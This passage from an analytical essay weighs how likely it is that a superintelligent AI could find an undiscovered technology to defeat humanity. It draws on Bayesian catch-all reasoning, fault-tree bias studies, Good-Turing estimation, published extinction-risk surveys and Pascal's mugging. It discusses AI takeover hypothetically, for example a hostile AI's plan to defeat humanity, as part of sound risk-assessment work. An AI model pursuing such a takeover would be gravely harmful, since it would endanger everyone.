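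MIRI also quotes Yudkowsky's objection to people who treat uncertainty as a reason for optimism, which is that you can't give yourself a 50% chance of winning the lottery "because either you win or you don't". The objection applies equally to people who treat uncertainty as a reason for pessimism. We know the chance of winning a lottery is small because we can count the tickets, but nobody can count the undiscovered technologies or say how many are decisive.

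A claim can be impossible to refute and still deserve a probability. Most astronomers think there is probably life elsewhere in the universe, although finding more lifeless planets could never prove them wrong. Their reasons include the number of planets and the chemistry they share. The quality of such indirect reasons matters more here than whether the claim passes Popper's test of falsifiability.

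### Something not on the list

In Bayesian reasoning, the probabilities of all the possibilities must add up to 1. If we list the hypotheses that anyone has described as $H_1, \dots, H_n$, and no two can be true together, then whatever probability is left goes to the *catch-all hypothesis*, "something not on our list":

$$P(H_c) = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(H_i)$$

Suppose a detective gives each of three suspects a 30% chance of being the murderer, and somebody else 10%. If two of the suspects turn out to have perfect alibis, that evidence raises the third suspect's chance to 75%, and it also raises the chance that the murderer is somebody else to 25%.

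Clearing one murder suspect makes the others more likely to be guilty, because somebody certainly committed the murder. But there may be no decisive technology, so ruling out nanotechnology doesn't imply that the AI would use something else. Ruling out one route makes an unknown route more likely only if we already have reason to believe that some route works. Otherwise, it leaves the probability of the unknown routes unchanged, or lowers it if the routes have something in common.

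It is also hard to update the probability of the catch-all. To do so, we need to know how likely the evidence would be if the catch-all were true, and "something not on our list" is too vague to determine that. If the missing technology needed only calculation, it would be surprising for a very capable AI to search for a year and find nothing powerful, but not if the technology needed ten years of experiments.

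Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, deal with this by giving the catch-all a set of probabilities instead of a single one. When someone proposes a new theory, they split the old catch-all into the new theory and a smaller catch-all. Applied to technology, their method would have included public-key cryptography in the catch-all until the 1970s and listed it separately afterwards. This keeps the reasoning consistent as new theories are added, but it doesn't supply the starting probabilities for the catch-all. A set that runs from near 0 to near 1 accurately describes ignorance but gives very little guidance.

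### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a reason to take the catch-all seriously. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted the evidence they already had at least as well as the ones they believed. One of his examples is Charles Darwin, who thought particles from all over a parent's body gathered in the reproductive organs and shaped the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and offspring might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. If he is right about this pattern, today's scientists are probably missing some good theories too.

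Stanford's argument concerns the limits of scientists' imagination, which makes it more specific than the observation that past theories were wrong. It is useful to proponents, who say that humans have not imagined everything that is possible. But an unconceived theory only needs to explain known facts, while an unconceived weapon has to work, be buildable, and be powerful enough to defeat everyone. Many of Stanford's alternatives would have given their discoverers no new power.

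Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, replies to Stanford that the chance that a theory has a rival nobody has thought of depends on circumstances, such as how the scientific community is organised and how long the theory has been around. A theory that thousands of ambitious people have tried to replace for a century is less likely to have such a rival than one that appeared last year.

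The same reasoning shows how much comfort to take from the fact that nobody has found a decisive technology. Let $p$ be the probability that one exists, before we consider that fact, and let $d$ be the chance that people would have found it by now if it did. The probability that it exists, given that nobody has found it, is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Let $p$ be the probability that a technology is possible, as estimated before anyone searched for it, and let $d$ be the chance that the search would have found it if it were possible. If $p$ is 50% and $d$ is 90%, a failed search lowers the probability to about 9%. If $d$ is only 10%, the probability falls to about 47%. People have searched very hard for better drugs and explosives, so $d$ should be fairly high for simple ones. For technologies that only a superhuman mind could find, $d$ is zero, so the failure of the human search is no evidence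 against them. We still have to estimate $p$ for these technologies, because a lack of evidence against them doesn't show that they exist.

### The car that won't start

People seem to give too little weight to whatever a list leaves out. The best-known evidence is an experiment that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1978. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes how they gave students a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full tree had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, mischief, and "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car wouldn't start, and estimated how many delays belonged to each branch.

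Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Two smaller groups, of 29 and 26, saw trees with three of the six main branches missing. The researchers told everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities. If the students had allowed for the missing branches, they would have counted those problems under "other". The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

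| Who judged, and what was missing | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with the shortened tree | "Other" if they had fully allowed for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

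The mechanics knew that cars have ignition systems, but they gave "other" only about half the weight it should have had. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three proposed explanations for this bias: people may not think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included the important ones. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject showed less bias, though they still didn't adjust fully.

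This supports proponents' complaint that critics examine the named technologies and forget the rest, but it suggests only a modest correction. In the table, estimates for "other" were too low by a factor of two to just over three. If a sceptic gave unknown technologies a 1% chance and made an error of the same size, the corrected figure would be 2% or 3%. The researchers also compared the groups with each other and not with repair records, so the experiment measures inconsistency, and even the full tree's figures could be wrong. Most importantly, the missing branches were real, whereas nobody knows whether the list of technologies is missing anything.

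The same bias should make us doubt an AI's plan. Anyone who lists the ways a takeover could fail will leave some out, just as the theorists who planned to build with diamond did not foresee the trouble with repairing microscope tips. A superintelligence would make a better list than we could, but it would still need an "other" branch. The less tested its technology, the more probability that branch should get.

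### The pull of a good story

Other biases make people overestimate a danger. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012) also found that a branch seemed more important to people when the researchers split it in two. Someone who divides "new weapons" into ten kinds may therefore make them sound more dangerous without adding any evidence.

Adding detail can also make an event seem more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because it requires the suspension and an invasion as well, but the forecasters gave it a higher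 probability. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the combination easier to believe.

A takeover story in which an AI invents a particular machine, hires a particular laboratory and attacks on a particular day is less probable than the claim that the AI wins somehow, though the story may feel more convincing. Proponents therefore have a fair reason to leave the technology unspecified, and readers should discount whatever confidence they got from the stories.

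Discussing a remote danger can make it seem more likely. Slovic and colleagues recall that in the 1970s leading scientists raised the hypothetical risks of combining DNA from different organisms and soon regretted it. The scarier the scenario, the more publicity it received, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Slovic and colleagues also describe research that found the opposite error, in which people living on flood plains tended to treat the largest flood they had experienced as the largest possible. Undiscovered technology could provoke either mistake. People might underestimate the danger because they have no past disasters to remember, or overestimate it because they have encountered it in so many novels and films.

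### Estimating the unseen

Statisticians do have a method for estimating the probability of something that has never appeared. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it from their work on German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If $N$ is the number of observations so far, and $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, then

$$P(\text{the next observation is a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

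Suppose a naturalist traps 100 moths, and 12 of them are each the only member of their species in the trap. The formula gives a 12% chance that the next moth will belong to a new species. If each of the 100 moths is equally likely to have arrived last, there is a 12% chance that the last arrival was one of those 12, in which case its species was new to the trap.

Suppose a historian sorts 200 important inventions by the physical effect that makes them work and finds that ten effects occur only once. The formula gives a 5% chance that the next important invention will use an effect not on the list.

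This number means much less than the one for moths because it depends on how the historian sorts the inventions. If the categories are narrow enough, every invention is the only one of its kind and the chance of something new is 100%, while broad enough categories make the chance zero. A biologist can also sort moths into species in more than one way, but the choices are much more limited.

The formula also assumes that each observation is an independent draw from a population that doesn't change. Invention violates both assumptions, because inventors work near earlier inventions and each success changes what they can try next. A superintelligence would also search differently from any human, so its discoveries would be drawn from a different population.

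Finally, a new invention need not be decisive. If the historian counted only technologies that had given someone control of the whole world, there would be none, so $N_1$ would be zero and the formula would give a zero chance of seeing one next. That zero would reflect a lack of data and would not prove safety.

### Published estimates

A few people have nevertheless published estimates. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen human-made risks at about 1 in 30 over the next hundred years. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent tyranny. He also put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, AI with the wrong goals at 1 in 10, and the total risk at 1 in 6. He warned that any of these figures could easily be three times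 too high or too low, which gives a range of about 1% to 10% for unforeseen risks.

Ord's 1 in 30 covers unforeseen dangers of every kind, including ones that people might create by accident, so we can't use it as the probability for undescribed technologies here. It also presumably excludes cases where an AI with the wrong goals uses an unforeseen technology to defeat humanity, since those would belong under AI in his table. He reached the figure by his own judgement rather than by calculation.

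In July 2008 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute surveyed the participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom reported their median estimates of the chance that various causes would wipe out humanity before 2100. Superintelligent AI and weapons made with molecular nanotechnology each got 5%, and extinction from any cause got 19%. The survey's table had no row for unforeseen causes. Its eight named causes add up to about 17.6%, which leaves less than two percentage points for everything else. This looks very much like the car experiment, although medians from separate questions don't have to add up, and some of the causes overlap, since "all wars" includes nuclear ones. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results with a grain of salt.

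The largest exercise of this kind was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events over a few months or years. Extinction was defined as a human population below 5,000. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among specialists in AI risk. The two groups debated for months, with prizes for persuasive arguments, but their estimates hardly moved closer together.

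The gap between the total and the named causes again gives a rough idea of how much probability people left for other dangers. AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases add up to about 0.46% for the superforecasters, less than half of their total. For the experts, they add up to about 4.6% out of 6%. The same caution about adding medians applies, and different experts answered different questions.

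The tournament's participants underestimated how fast AI would improve. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to trust their figures for AI less, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about weapons.

None of these surveys asked how likely it is that a superintelligence could find a decisive technology. An estimate of extinction from AI also depends, among other things, on whether anyone will build a superintelligence and whether it will want to harm people. Someone who says 3% might think there is a 30% chance that a hostile superintelligence will appear and a 10% chance that it could win. Someone else might also say 3%, but think the chances are 10% and 30%. They would give the same survey answer despite disagreeing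 about the power of undiscovered technology.

### Pascal's mugging

Because the stakes are so high, some people conclude that even a tiny probability justifies drastic action. Yudkowsky described the problem with this reasoning in 2007 and called it *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger promises to use magic powers to save a vast number of lives if you give him five dollars. You think there is a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth. He then promises to save a thousand trillion lives, so the expected benefit of paying him is a thousand lives. If you lower your estimate of the probability, he can promise to save more lives. Someone who always acts on expected value seems bound to pay, which is absurd.

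The argument from undiscovered technology can resemble the mugging if its defenders say only that nobody can rule out a decisive invention, since nobody can rule out the stranger's powers either. An undiscovered technology might let an AI destroy humanity, but another might protect humanity from the AI or cure most diseases. If we know nothing about any of these technologies, we have no obvious reason to count only the dangers.

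Proponents say they are not relying on tiny probabilities. MIRI's essay quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who complains that people treat disaster as depending on "distant possibilities" when he thinks most of the outcomes are bad. Soares puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI above 90%. These estimates may be wrong, but anyone who accepts them is not falling for Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of a huge loss drives the decision.

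If proponents claim a high probability, they need evidence that a decisive technology is likely to exist and that an AI is likely to find and use it. "You can't rule it out" doesn't support that claim. If they claim only that the chance is greater than zero, their argument has the same problem as the stranger's request for five dollars.

A wide range of probabilities lies between these positions, and most of it covers familiar kinds of risk. Slovic and colleagues report that about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir was first filled, and it is reasonable for engineers to prepare for that. If the chance that an undiscovered technology would let an AI defeat humanity were 1 in 300, it would be worth spending a great deal to reduce it, even though a sceptic would be right that it probably won't happen.

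To dismiss the danger entirely, a sceptic needs a far smaller probability, and people are bad at judging when such a small probability is justified. In another experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people chose which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of at least a million to one, they were right only 90% of the time. These were laypeople answering quiz-like questions. Physicists can justify much greater confidence that a perpetual-motion machine won't work, because the laws of thermodynamics rule it out, but no comparable law covers everything that ordinary atoms can do.
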